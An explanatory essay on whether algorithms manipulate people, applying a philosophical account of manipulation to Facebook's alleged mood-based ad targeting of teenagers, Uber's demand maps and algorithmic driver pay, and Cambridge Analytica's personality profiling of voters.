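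A third group of philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson suggest that people might talk as if machines could manipulate, even if they literally can't. They also consider asking what purpose the concept of manipulation serves and then changing it to include machines. Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. The looser sense fits the way people talk and may be enough to put users on their guard, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whom to blame.

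The remaining verdict is that the people who built or used the system are responsible. The software manipulates customers because its designers did not take enough care to prevent it. Baron defends a similar view of human manipulators, arguing that they need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. The shop's managers chose sales as the only goal, supplied data about people's nights and never checked who was buying. They could have removed signals likely to reveal distress, or looked for groups whose purchases had suddenly jumped.

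Carelessness is the most useful of these answers for judging the shop, because an investigator can check what precautions it took without finding written proof of intent. It also fits the idea of a manipulative practice, although Susser and colleagues would have to loosen their requirement of intention to adopt it. The answer is awkward when the designers have been careful and the software finds the rule anyway, because it implies that nobody has manipulated the customers, even though they are in the same position as before.

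It may also be unclear whose carelessness matters. The shop may have bought the software from one company and the data from another, while a social network delivers the advertisements. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that when online systems maximise engagement, the resulting manipulation can emerge from the whole arrangement, even if it can't be traced to any individual's intentions. They compare it to collective action.

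A company that studies its sales is also unlikely to stay ignorant for long. Eventually a manager will notice that a tenth of the users are buying a quarter of the blankets, mostly after midnight, and will look at the advertisement they have been shown. If she leaves the rule running and doesn't tell the customers, the company can no longer say that nobody intended the effect.

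## Advertising to teenagers at vulnerable moments

In the invented example, the blanket shop's software came across unhappy customers by itself. In 2017 an Australian newspaper accused Facebook of deliberately looking for unhappy teenagers and offering them to advertisers. Facebook denied it, and the argument was still going on in 2026.

### The leaked document

The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (2017) described a 23-page internal document by two of Facebook's senior Australian executives. According to the newspaper, the document stated that Facebook could work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure" by monitoring their posts, pictures, interactions and internet activity in real time. It also mentioned "moments when young people need a confidence boost" and moments to do with body confidence and losing weight.

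The newspaper took its user numbers from a presentation meant for one of Australia's four largest banks. The database included 6.4 million people in Australia and New Zealand. The 1.9 million high school students among them had an average age of 16. The rest were university students and young workers, so most were probably adults, although the newspaper reported that some users were as young as 14.

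The document also described a weekly pattern in which young people built confidence from Monday to Thursday and broadcast their achievements over the weekend. Facebook would share its detailed information on mood shifts only with companies that signed a non-disclosure agreement.

An advertiser who knows the weekly pattern in teenagers' moods can run a campaign about confidence every Tuesday without knowing how any particular teenager feels. To reach one girl at the moment she feels like a failure, somebody has to monitor her individually in real time. The Australian reported that Facebook could do this and that advertisers could make use of it. The passages it quoted support the first claim better than the second, because none of them explains how an advertiser would order such a campaign. The newspaper noted that the workings of Facebook's advertising system were a closely guarded secret.

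### Facebook's two replies

Facebook first apologised. The Australian wrote that the company had admitted it was wrong to target young children in this way, but Facebook conceded less in the statement the newspaper quoted. A spokeswoman promised to investigate a "process failure", because the research had not gone through Facebook's required review of work on young people or their emotions. She added that the data was aggregated and contained nothing that could identify anyone. Facebook refused to say whether it did the same in other countries.

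Facebook then published a firmer denial, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), which called the premise of the story misleading and said that the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". Facebook said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used it to target advertisements. Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens* reported that Facebook did not dispute that the document existed.

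Facebook therefore denied that it sold such a tool or had used this analysis for advertising but, as Susser and colleagues pointed out, it did not deny that it could tell when teenagers felt bad. Its wording also does not rule out indirect targeting, since an advertiser who cannot select "insecure" as a category may still be able to select something that insecure teenagers tend to do.

### Applying the 2019 account

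Susser and colleagues found all three marks of a manipulative practice in what the newspaper described. It was hidden, because few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment. It exploited a weakness by design, since its purpose was to find and use moments of emotional vulnerability. It also targeted individuals. They called the practice "manipulative beyond any doubt" and said the only question was whether Facebook had done it.

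These two statements are compatible because the first is a judgement about a kind of conduct. Someone can be sure that performing surgery while drunk is reckless without knowing whether a particular surgeon ever did it. Susser and colleagues were less careful in their introduction, where they wrote that journalists had "discovered that Facebook allows advertisers to target vulnerable teenagers". The evidence they cite supports only the conditional claim they make later.

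The verdict also depends on which version of the practice took place. Suppose the bank used only the weekly pattern and, on Monday evenings, showed every young Australian an advertisement about feeling confident with money. If the bank hid the reason for the timing, Susser and colleagues could still call this manipulative, but they would worry about it less because it would not single anyone out. The phrase "beyond any doubt" fits only the version in which a system watches individual teenagers.

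Their account also requires that someone intend the influence to be hidden. The non-disclosure agreement is weak evidence of that intent, because companies often keep sales research from their competitors. The practice itself is better evidence. No advertiser would tell a fifteen-year-old that she was seeing a lipstick ad because she seemed to feel worthless, so anyone who knowingly ran such a campaign would almost certainly have meant to keep the reason from her.

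### A former executive's account

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and became its director of global public policy. In her memoir *Careless People*, published in March 2025, she says that the targeting was real. According to After Babel's *What Careless People Teaches Us About the Tech Lobby’s Playbook*, she found out after the Australian reporter asked Facebook for a comment and she joined the team handling the publicity. The team considered promising to put things right, but then discovered that emotional targeting was widespread.

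Her main example involves a beauty company. In a passage that MediaPost quotes, she says Facebook tracked when girls aged 13 to 17 deleted selfies so that it could show them a beauty advertisement at that moment.

In April 2025 Wynn-Williams repeated the allegation under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. She said that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). A week later, in written answers to senators' questions, she said that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years at the company. She also said that Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, had "systematically" identified teenagers in a fragile state and sold access to them (Wynn-Williams, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*).

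The selfie example is more specific than anything the newspaper quoted, since it includes a trigger, a product and an age group. But Wynn-Williams worked in policy, not advertising sales, and seems to have learned of the practice from colleagues during the crisis. Her accounts also differ slightly, because in the book Facebook shows the girl the advertisement, while in her testimony it tells advertisers that it is a good time to advertise to her. An investigator would look for evidence of the book's version in Facebook's ad delivery records and evidence of the testimony's version in its dealings with clients.

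The documents Wynn-Williams cites in her written answers prove less than she concludes. One is marketing research from 2016 on how brands can "tap into emotions", which advertisers were trying to do long before Facebook. Another is a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability. Emotional stability is a lasting trait, not a passing mood, and companies apply for patents on many things they never build.

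Meta dismissed the book as a mixture of old claims and "false accusations about our executives", Lima-Strong reports. It also obtained an arbitrator's order barring her from promoting the book, because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. On emotional targeting, Meta kept referring people to its 2017 statement.

### What the internal messages show

A week after the hearing, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee released messages that make the 2017 statement harder to rely on. His letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, quoted two senior employees discussing how to respond to The Australian (Grassley, 2025). Joel Kaplan, then vice-president for global public policy, asked whether it was true that "we can’t confirm that we don’t target on the basis of insecurity" or of how someone was feeling. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied,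 "That’s correct, unfortunately."

Sherman was less certain in private than Facebook was in public, though it is unclear why. He may have known that the company did target people in this way. He may also have meant that nobody had checked, or that some of the behaviour advertisers could select was too closely connected to mood for the company to deny the practice outright. This last reading fits a message from another employee, who called the matter "a slippery slope" because there was some level of behavioural targeting.

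In September 2025, Senators Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley also cited a draft presentation about a 2014 Facebook study. According to *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), published by Grassley's office, Facebook studied 1,000 people aged 13 to 24 to learn, among other things, which emotional triggers made them share branded material. The presentation's intended audience included brands, advertising agencies and Facebook's own sales staff.

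This does not by itself contradict the 2017 denial, although the senators thought it appeared to. A company can study what makes young people share things, and pass the results to advertisers, without being able to target advertisements according to people's moods. The study does show that Facebook was researching teenagers' emotions for commercial purposes three years before the leak.

By then Meta had sent Grassley's staff some research it had already published and pointed them to a policy on requests for new targeting categories, which it had updated in response to the 2017 article. It had not questioned the accuracy of the messages. In March 2026 Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) wrote that Meta had still not fully answered. Grassley asked again in July, a month after Wynn-Williams sued the company (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company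 Disregarded Child Safety Risks*, 2026).

None of the documents the senators quote records an actual campaign. A delivery log showing that a deleted photograph had triggered an advertisement would prove that such a campaign ran, and a contract with the beauty company might also prove it.

### Lawsuits and new advertising rules

Meta has faced much larger legal claims over young users. In a 2026 trial in Los Angeles, Meta and Google were found liable for harm to a 20-year-old who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, and she won a total of $6 million (Fortune, 2026). That August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. According to Ortutay (2026), the states' lawsuit accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding those features from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

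Neither case established that Meta timed advertisements to teenagers' moods. A company could design a feed that keeps a girl scrolling until two in the morning without showing her an advertisement because she deleted a photograph, and vice versa. The settlement also ended the states' trial before a verdict. The measures Ortutay lists include daily time limits, no notifications during school hours, better age checks and limits on showing "like" counts. The claim about children's data is closest to the 2017 case, because mood targeting needs data, but it does not concern what Meta worked out from that data.

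In 2021 Meta stopped advertisers from targeting under-18s by their interests or activity, leaving only age, gender and location. In January 2023 it announced that it would remove gender as well, and that what teenagers did in its apps would no longer affect which advertisements they saw. Under that rule, deleting a selfie could not trigger a beauty advertisement. Outsiders cannot easily check whether Meta follows the rule, and it may not protect a thirteen-year-old who has registered as an adult.

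### Reading a mood from a screen

In 2018 Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues tested whether software could detect depression from Facebook posts, which bears on whether Facebook could have done what the document described. They studied the posts of 683 hospital patients, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression in their medical records, and trained the software on what the patients had posted before the diagnosis. Given one patient with depression and one without, it would pick the one with depression about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

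This is far too unreliable for a doctor, but an advertiser can be wrong about many people and still make money, as the blanket shop did. But the study concerned adults and a lasting illness, and the software had months or years of posts to learn from. Telling how a teenager feels on a given day is a different task. Ethan Kross and colleagues compared people's Facebook posts with how they said they felt, and found that the number of emotional words was a poor guide to their mood. This result does not rule out better methods, because a platform can track much more than words, including what people delete and how late they stay up.

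Facebook's best-known experiment on emotion relied on counting emotional words. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and others saw fewer that contained negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors counted the emotional words these people used in their own posts and published the results in 2014.

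| What Facebook reduced | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' positive posts | down 0.1 percentage points | up 0.04 points |
| Friends' negative posts | up 0.06 points | down 0.07 points |

The largest of these changes was one fewer positive word in every thousand. The largest standardized effect was 0.02, meaning that the average shifted by a fiftieth of the normal spread between people. Kramer and his co-authors argued that even tiny effects matter on a network of that size. The journal later published an expression of concern, because the users may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

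This experiment shows that Facebook was willing to alter emotional content secretly, and that users' language changed very slightly as a result. It does not prove that Facebook can control its users' moods, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Users may have felt a little different, or they may simply have matched the tone of what they were reading. Facebook was not looking for people who already felt low or trying to sell them anything.

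### Whether the timing works

Wynn-Williams told the senators that people are more likely to buy something when they don't feel good about themselves. Some laboratory evidence supports this. In 2008 Cynthia Cryder and colleagues showed 33 people either a sad film clip or a neutral one and then let them bid for a water bottle. Those who saw the sad clip offered $2.11 on average, compared with $0.56 for the others. With so few participants, the true difference could be much smaller. Watching a film about somebody else's loss also differs from disliking one's own photograph, and a girl who has just deleted a selfie might put her phone away instead of buying something.

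To find out, a company would have to show the same beauty advertisement to some girls just after they deleted a selfie and to similar girls at random times, then compare sales. Neither The Australian nor Wynn-Williams reported such figures. Nobody should run this comparison on teenagers now, but Meta could have run it on its own system. An outside researcher would have needed Meta's help.

Susser and colleagues judge a practice by its expected effect, but even for them it would matter whether timing ads to teenagers' vulnerable moments works. If Facebook had tested the timing and found that it made no difference, its managers would have had little reason to expect it to change anyone's decision. A beauty company that paid for the timing without seeing those results would still have expected it to work.

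## How Uber steers its drivers

Drivers posted screenshots of Uber's maps and messages online, so there is better evidence of what Uber did than of Facebook timing advertisements to teenagers' moods. Nobody outside Meta has produced such an advertisement. The dispute about Uber is mostly over whether its maps and messages were manipulative.

For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), Rosenblat and Stark spent nine months studying five online forums for drivers, collected about 1,350 items and interviewed seven drivers. *The Taking Economy* (Calo and Rosenblat, 2017) added newer material and Uber's emailed replies. For the April 2017 *New York Times* article, Noam Scheiber interviewed several dozen drivers, social scientists, and current and former Uber officials. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that drivers who post on forums may have stronger opinions or worse experiences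 than most. Their material is therefore a better guide to what Uber's system could do to a driver than to how often it did so.

### Why Uber wants more drivers on the road

Uber and its drivers both make money from rides, but Uber wants more drivers on the road than the drivers do. Suppose passengers request 60 rides in an hour at $12 each, and Uber keeps a quarter of every fare. With 20 drivers on the road, each gives three rides and earns $27. With 30 drivers, each gives two rides and earns $18. Uber collects $180 either way, and its passengers wait less when there are more drivers.

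When passengers outnumber drivers in an area, Uber temporarily raises prices there, which it calls surge pricing. Drivers like a surge, but it ends when enough of them turn up. Uber doesn't pay drivers while they wait for a request, so waiting drivers cost it very little. "They have no cost, but we have cost", a British driver told Binns, Stein and colleagues in their Oxford-led study, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025).

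Uber classed its drivers as independent contractors, which limited its duties under labour law. (The UK Supreme Court rejected that classification in 2021.) But treating drivers as contractors also meant that Uber couldn't order them to work on a busy Saturday night, as an employer could, so it had to make them want to.

Uber also had blunter tools. Rosenblat and Stark report that drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride without seeing the destination, and that Uber could suspend those who turned down or cancelled too many. In Savannah, Georgia, a minimum-fare ride left the driver with $3.20 at most, before petrol. Uber defended hiding destinations as a way to stop drivers from avoiding certain neighbourhoods. Drivers know that they can't see the destination and what happens if they refuse too often, so these rules are not hidden influence in the 2019 sense.

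### Maps of present and future demand

Uber's app shows drivers a coloured map of demand. As Calo and Rosenblat describe it, yellow means that demand is rising, orange that a surge may start soon, and red that one is under way. Until October 2015 the map also gave the exact surge price in each area. Uber then removed the prices and kept the colours, and Calo and Rosenblat compare the result to a bait-and-switch.

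A driver who heads for a red area may not earn the higher rate. The price depends on where the passenger is, so a driver can arrive in an area paying 3.5 times the normal fare and get a request from a neighboring area at 1.5 times. Other drivers may have followed the same map and ended the surge. One driver posted that he had waited 30 minutes in a surge area without getting a request.

Uber's messages blurred the same distinction. An email to drivers in New Orleans listed the weekend's events and said Uber expected high demand. The driver who posted it added, "IT SHOULD SURGE". When another driver complained that a supposedly record night was dead, Uber's support staff replied that the forecast relied on previous years and would never be completely accurate.

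Susser and colleagues call the maps clearly manipulative because they are designed to mislead drivers by mixing real-time and predicted demand. The maps fit their idea of hidden influence because a driver can reason well about where to go and still go wrong if she mistakes a prediction about the next hour for current demand.

The word "intentionally" is harder to support. Uber removed the prices deliberately, but Calo and Rosenblat had no access to its internal decisions and could not establish why. The company might have found, for instance, that prices often changed before drivers arrived. Drivers could also learn what the colours meant, and experienced drivers routinely told newcomers not to "chase the surge", so the maps probably misled new drivers most. Misleading them is enough to make the practice manipulative if Uber wanted them to misread the maps, but not if it merely designed the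 maps badly.

### Messages at the end of a shift

When a driver tried to log off, Uber might ask whether she was sure, tell her that demand was very high in her area and urge her to keep earning. Another version of the message told her she was $10 away from making $330. Susser and colleagues judge that these messages were not manipulative because, although they appealed to people's desire to complete goals, even meaningless ones, they were neither hidden nor closely targeted.

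This seems right about the $330. The driver can see the number, knows who sent it and can guess that Uber wants her to carry on. She may not notice at first that there is always another number just ahead, but she would if she thought about it for a minute. But she can't check the claim about demand from her car. If demand was ordinary and Uber knew it, Uber deceived her, which is manipulation under the 2019 account.

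Uber also offered drivers their next ride before they had finished the current one. Scheiber compared this to Netflix, where watching another episode takes less effort than stopping. After complaints, Uber let drivers switch the queue off, but it was on by default and came back on after a break. Susser and colleagues say that the queue exploits people's need for time to decide, but that it isn't obviously manipulative, since drivers "likely do not feel tricked". Philosophers who think open pressure can manipulate would be more likely to call it manipulative. Susser and colleagues leave room for other ethical objections, and driver fatigue is an obvious one.

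The 2019 account gives no separate verdict on the app's game-like displays of hours, rides and earnings. Critics compared these displays to gambling machines, which can draw people into a compulsion to keep playing, as the anthropologist Natasha Schüll found. Drivers can see the displays, and many will recognise the pull of a game. Under the 2019 account, the displays would be manipulative only if Uber meant to hide their purpose.

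Susser and colleagues also don't say whether it was manipulative for Uber employees to message drivers under women's names. Most drivers were men, and experiments had suggested that they were more likely to respond to a woman. The messages fit the definition of manipulation fairly easily, because drivers had a false belief about who was writing to them and did not know that someone had chosen the name to get a response. This looks like a clearer case than the maps, because the false names must have been deliberate. The names probably affected drivers' earnings less, though, since a map could send them across the city for nothing.

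### Do drivers work towards a daily target?

The message about $330 relies on drivers caring about reaching a particular sum. Susser and colleagues, following Scheiber, describe people's preoccupation with goals as a robust finding, but the evidence on drivers is more mixed.

In 1997 the economist Colin Camerer and three colleagues studied New York taxi drivers' trip records and found that drivers tended to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. This would make sense if drivers go home once they reach a daily target. They would earn more for the same total hours by working longer on good days and less on bad ones. Because the researchers calculated the hourly wage by dividing earnings by hours, any record that overstated the hours also understated the wage. Such errors create the same pattern, and the researchers tried to correct for them.

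Henry Farber later analysed New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked more when earnings were better. Keith Chen and Michael Sheldon, using Uber's own data, found that its drivers extended their sessions during surges. Neil Thakral and Linh Tô then found that taxi drivers were more likely to stop after an unexpectedly good spell, but mainly if it was recent. Money earned early in the shift had little effect, which suggests that drivers adjust their targets as the day goes on.

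Drivers therefore do not seem to set a fixed sum and stop when they reach it. But these studies looked for targets that drivers set themselves, whereas Uber's message gives them one. A driver who had never thought about $330 might still stay out to earn the last $10. Uber could measure this effect with an A/B test of the message.

If some drivers do have earnings targets, Uber has a reason to raise those targets. A driver who stops at $300 goes home early on a busy night, when passengers most need her. A message about $330 gives her a new target just as she reaches the old one.

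### Goals matched to a driver's bills

Susser and colleagues imagine Uber matching the goals in its earnings messages to a driver's bills, instead of setting them arbitrarily, and sending the messages when she is desperate. If Uber hid this from her, they say, "manipulation would be a worry".

Suppose a driver named Rosa owes $330 in rent on Friday. On Thursday night, as she tries to log off, the app tells her she is $10 away from making $330. The wording is the same as in the real message, and she can still see that Uber sent it and what Uber wants. But she doesn't know that Uber chose that figure because of her rent. She might take it for a coincidence, or even a sign that she should keep driving.

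Uber gives different drivers different bonus targets for reasons they can't see, though there is no evidence that it has matched goals to drivers' bills. Rosenblat and Stark report that Uber offered hourly pay guarantees only to selected drivers. Support staff said the company rotated the offers to be as fair as possible, but it didn't disclose how it chose drivers. Years later, in *The House Always Wins*, Dubal described a driver called Domingo who was one ride short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus. In some weeks he got no such offer, though his friends did.

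Domingo relied on bonuses because his ordinary pay was so low. He knew how many rides he needed and how much he would get for them. An open offer like this is persuasion, or something closer to coercion if he has no acceptable alternative. But he could not know why the target was 96 rides. Uber may have set the same target for thousands of drivers, or it may have estimated how many rides he in particular would give for $100.

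According to Boston University's *Behind the Myth of Gig Work Benefits*, Dubal says that gig companies constantly experiment to see which incentives and payments work best for the companies. Such experiments could bring a company close to the hypothetical case even if no one looked at a driver's bills. Software might detect that certain drivers respond strongly to goals in the last days of the month, when many people's rent is due, and send those drivers more goals then.

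### Paying drivers differently for the same work

Uber originally paid drivers by distance and time, and took a fixed share of the fare. In many places it now uses algorithmic pay, which sets an amount for each trip. Dubal (2023), in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, argues that companies use this freedom to pay individuals differently. She explained in Marketplace's *How ride hail companies use data to pay drivers less* (2023) that two people can do the same work at the same time and get very different wages because of what the company knows about them. Her evidence comes mainly from nine years of fieldwork and thousands of hours of conversations with workers, which is a good way to learn how drivers experience the system but can't show what the software takes into account.

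New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported that siblings who compared their Uber apps found nearly identical jobs at slightly different pay. Uber replied that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers", according to WYSU (2023). It denied considering a driver's race, acceptance rate, total earnings or past trips. It also mentioned a bonus of $1 a ride for electric cars, so two drivers can see different pay for an innocent reason.

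Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors in February 2024 about the "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences and behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with this. He also spoke of offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", which sounds as if pay varies by driver too, though the first remark alone might mean only that Uber decides who sees a trip and pays everyone the same for it.

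Two studies have since used trip records to look for the effects of algorithmic pay. Binns and colleagues compared pay before and after the 2023 change, using Uber's data on 258 UK drivers who had used their legal right to get a copy. Kala's preliminary paper, *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2025), used data that 647 American drivers had contributed to a research group. Uber had switched most US markets to algorithmic pay at different times in 2022 and left some on the old system, so Kala could compare drivers under the two systems.

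| | Binns and colleagues (UK) | Kala (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1.5 million | 1.9 million |
| Drivers' pay | Fell from £22.20 to £19.06 an hour, including waiting time and after inflation | Fell by about $1 a trip, or 6.3% |
| Passengers' fares | Rose | Fell by $2.88 a trip |
| Drivers' waiting time | Rose | Fell by 1.7 minutes a trip |

Both studies found that pay fell, but they disagree about fares and waiting. Kala's comparison markets make it easier to separate the effect of the new pay system from other changes. Binns and colleagues had no comparison markets and say they cannot isolate the system's effect on pay. Their volunteers signed up through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers.

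Uber told the BBC that its share of fares had been stable for years. Binns and colleagues found that the mean share stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on others, and it tended to take a larger share of expensive fares. As a result, the amount it kept per hour of a driver's trips, before its other costs, rose by 38%.

Pay also became less equal. Among the 114 UK drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. This could happen without personalisation, for instance if the new system paid better for trips that only some drivers liked.

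Kala tested for personalisation more directly by looking at how often drivers rejected rides. If Uber learns from rejections how little each driver will accept, drivers who seldom refuse should lose the most from the change. They did, and for a typical driver, a rejection rate 10 percentage points lower meant losing about another $14 a month.

This result could also arise if Uber made every driver identical offers, because algorithmic pay favours drivers who are choosy. Suppose Uber offers two drivers the same ten trips, all equally long, and pays $14 for five of them and $18 for the rest. One driver accepts everything and averages $16. The other refuses the $14 trips and averages $18. Under the old system, all ten trips would have paid the same, so refusing some would not have raised her average. To rule this explanation out, a researcher would need data on the offers that drivers rejected,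 which Kala did not have. The British data are slight evidence against it, since the drivers who kept or improved their hourly pay tended to accept more rides.

### What a low offer hides

Even if Uber does set pay individually, it isn't obviously manipulating anyone. Pay changes a driver's options. If Uber offers Rosa $9 for a trip instead of $12 because she would accept $9, it has made her options worse. That may be unfair, but she knows what she will get and can turn it down. The false map changes what she believes about her options without changing the options themselves.

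But keeping the reason for the offer secret can also affect how she judges it. Rosa may assume that the offer is $9 because the evening is quiet, in which case waiting for a better one would be pointless. If the real reason is that she accepted the last 20 offers, she might do better to wait. On the 2019 account, Uber would be manipulating her if it deliberately relied on that mistake.

Drivers used to be better able to judge an offer. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on more than 60 features of each trip to see whether past pay predicted later pay. Models trained on 2022 data failed badly on trips from 2023, after the change, so drivers' experience of what a trip should pay probably became much less useful too. Models trained on the new data did well, which suggests that drivers could eventually learn the new patterns. But drivers see only their own trips, while the models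 were trained on data from many drivers. Uber also forbids UK drivers to ask passengers what they paid. In December 2024 it began showing drivers its average weekly share, but it doesn't break this down by trip.

Kala's paper includes a mathematical model of what drivers could do if they understood such a system. In the model, Uber makes a driver one offer, sees whether she accepts, and then makes another. A driver who would work for little has a reason to refuse the first offer, because refusing makes her look choosier and can raise the second. Drivers who consider only the current offer earn less on average. If real pay works like this, Uber profits from drivers who don't realise that accepting $9 tonight may lower what it offers them tomorrow.

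## Cambridge Analytica and messages matched to personality

Most of the people in Cambridge Analytica's Facebook data were friends of people who had taken a personality quiz. They had never dealt with the company themselves, unlike the drivers Uber learns about by recording how they work.

Cambridge Analytica told political campaigns that it could collect data on voters, predict their personalities, choose messages to suit them and deliver each message to the right people. Investigators later confirmed the early steps in detail but found much less evidence for the later ones.

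### A paid quiz and a false promise

Phillips, writing for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Opinion of the Commission*, described the early steps. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not contest the case, so the FTC accepted its own lawyers' version of the facts without a trial.

In June 2014 Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate, SCL Elections, signed a contract with a company run by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge. Survey firms paid Americans a few dollars each to answer Kogan's questions and give his app access to their Facebook profiles. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid the project's costs of more than $500,000 and added their own questions, including some about national security for an American client.

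Half of the participants initially refused to give the app access. Kogan and the company then added the promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each person's Facebook user ID, which links directly to their profile. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people in the United States gave the app access.

On the 2019 account, the best-documented manipulation in the affair influenced a decision about sharing data, not about voting. The company added a false promise after some people had refused to share their data, and others then agreed because of it.

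### The friends who never took the quiz

At the time, Facebook let an app collect data about its users' friends unless the friends had changed their privacy settings. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop this, but gave existing apps another year. Kogan already had an app, which made him an attractive partner. The average quiz-taker exposed the data of about 200 friends.

The best-known figure, 87 million accounts, is Facebook's upper estimate worldwide. Phillips put the number of friends at 50 to 65 million, including at least 30 million identifiable people in the United States. These friends can complain that strangers took their data without asking, but nobody manipulated them at this stage, because they made no decision about the app.

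### How likes predict personality

The plan relied on research that Michal Kosinski and two colleagues published in 2013. They used a common model of personality with five traits: openness to new experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry). More than 58,000 Facebook users had taken personality tests and shared their likes, the public record of pages they had approved of.

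The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of about 55,000 likes, and entered a 1 wherever a person had liked something. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they then reduced the columns to 100 components, each representing a pattern of things that the same people tend to like. They worked out how the components related to the test scores, and used this to predict the scores of people whose results they had not used to build the model.

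A like need not have an obvious connection to the trait it suggests. In one of Phillips's examples, liking pages about George W. Bush, hip-hop and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* could point to a conservative and conventional personality.

*Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that the correlations between predicted and tested traits ranged from 0.29 to 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a later analysis of many such studies, by Azucar and colleagues, that found similar correlations, from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

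A correlation of 0.4 is poor for judging one person. If scores follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation will correctly place about 63% of people in the more or less extraverted half of the population, compared with 50% by guessing. It does better with groups. The 10% of people it rates most extraverted will, on average, be more extraverted than about three quarters of the population.

*Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* repeats a popular claim that, given 300 likes, an algorithm can infer someone's personality more accurately than their spouse can. This makes the method sound more powerful than it is, because accuracy here means agreement with the person's own answers to a questionnaire. Spouses are not especially good at guessing those answers, but they know a great deal that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

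### What the company knew about voters

Kogan trained his own model on the quiz-takers and applied it to their friends. He generally treated a score as reliable only if the person had liked at least ten pages. He and the company then matched the profiles to American voter records by name, date of birth and location.

In a 2016 speech, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, said the company could "predict the personality of every single adult in the United States of America". The company claimed in its marketing material to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, investigated the company for three years and seized its computers and servers. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) said the 5,000 figure appeared to be an exaggeration.

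The letter lists some of the data the company held in September 2015. It had about 50 data points from voter files on 160 million people, about 500 from consumer records on the same number, and 3,000 from another supplier on 100 million. It had personality data on only 30 million people, with ten data points each. Even someone who appeared in every data set in the letter would have had about 4,150 data points, although the ICO did not have a complete list.

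The number of data points is also a poor measure of how much is known about a person. The list includes 570 data points per person about Facebook likes. Phillips reports that Kogan supplied information on whether people had liked each of about 500 pages the company had picked. If those account for most of the 570, many of the data points recorded only that someone had not liked a page.

The ICO found that the company mostly used free, widely available software and standard methods, and it found no sign of secret technology. The models' predictions were somewhat accurate for people whose data was used in training, but probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their leaders were saying in public.

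### From profiles to advertisements

Christopher Wylie, a former employee turned whistleblower, said the company built models to target people's "inner demons". Nix said its data showed exactly which messages would appeal to which audiences. He illustrated this in his speech with two advertisements for gun rights. Anxious, conscientious voters would see a burglar's hand breaking a window, while traditional, agreeable ones would see a father and child out hunting.

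The ICO found a less personal approach, in which the company used its scores to identify clusters of similar people whom campaigns could target. Some scores predicted personality, but others predicted how often someone voted and which party they favoured, information any campaign would want.

The evidence is weakest on whether campaigns used the data to deliver their messages. The ICO understood that SCL had used its profiling to help target Facebook advertisements at particular groups of voters, and suspected that some of Kogan's data had been used in the 2016 presidential election. But it could not determine from the digital evidence whether any specific part of a campaign had used that data.

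Some accounts also link the company to Britain's vote to leave the European Union. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), by Almog Simchon and colleagues, states that Cambridge Analytica was involved in the Vote Leave campaign. The ICO concluded that the company was not involved in the referendum beyond some early enquiries about UKIP's data. UKIP was a party that wanted to leave. The data Kogan supplied could not have been used in the referendum because it covered American voters. The confusion may come from AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that placed advertisements for both SCL and Vote Leave.

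### What the penalties were for

Most of the settlement money has come from Meta. Kint (2026) lists most of these settlements in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*.

| Year of settlement | Who brought the claim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FTC, for deceiving users about control of their data | $5 billion |
| 2019 | US financial regulator, for misleading investors about data misuse | $100 million |
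| 2019 | ICO | £500,000 |
| 2022 | Facebook users | $725 million |
| 2025 | Shareholders, against Facebook's directors | $190 million |
| 2026 | 46 US states and two territories | $459 million |

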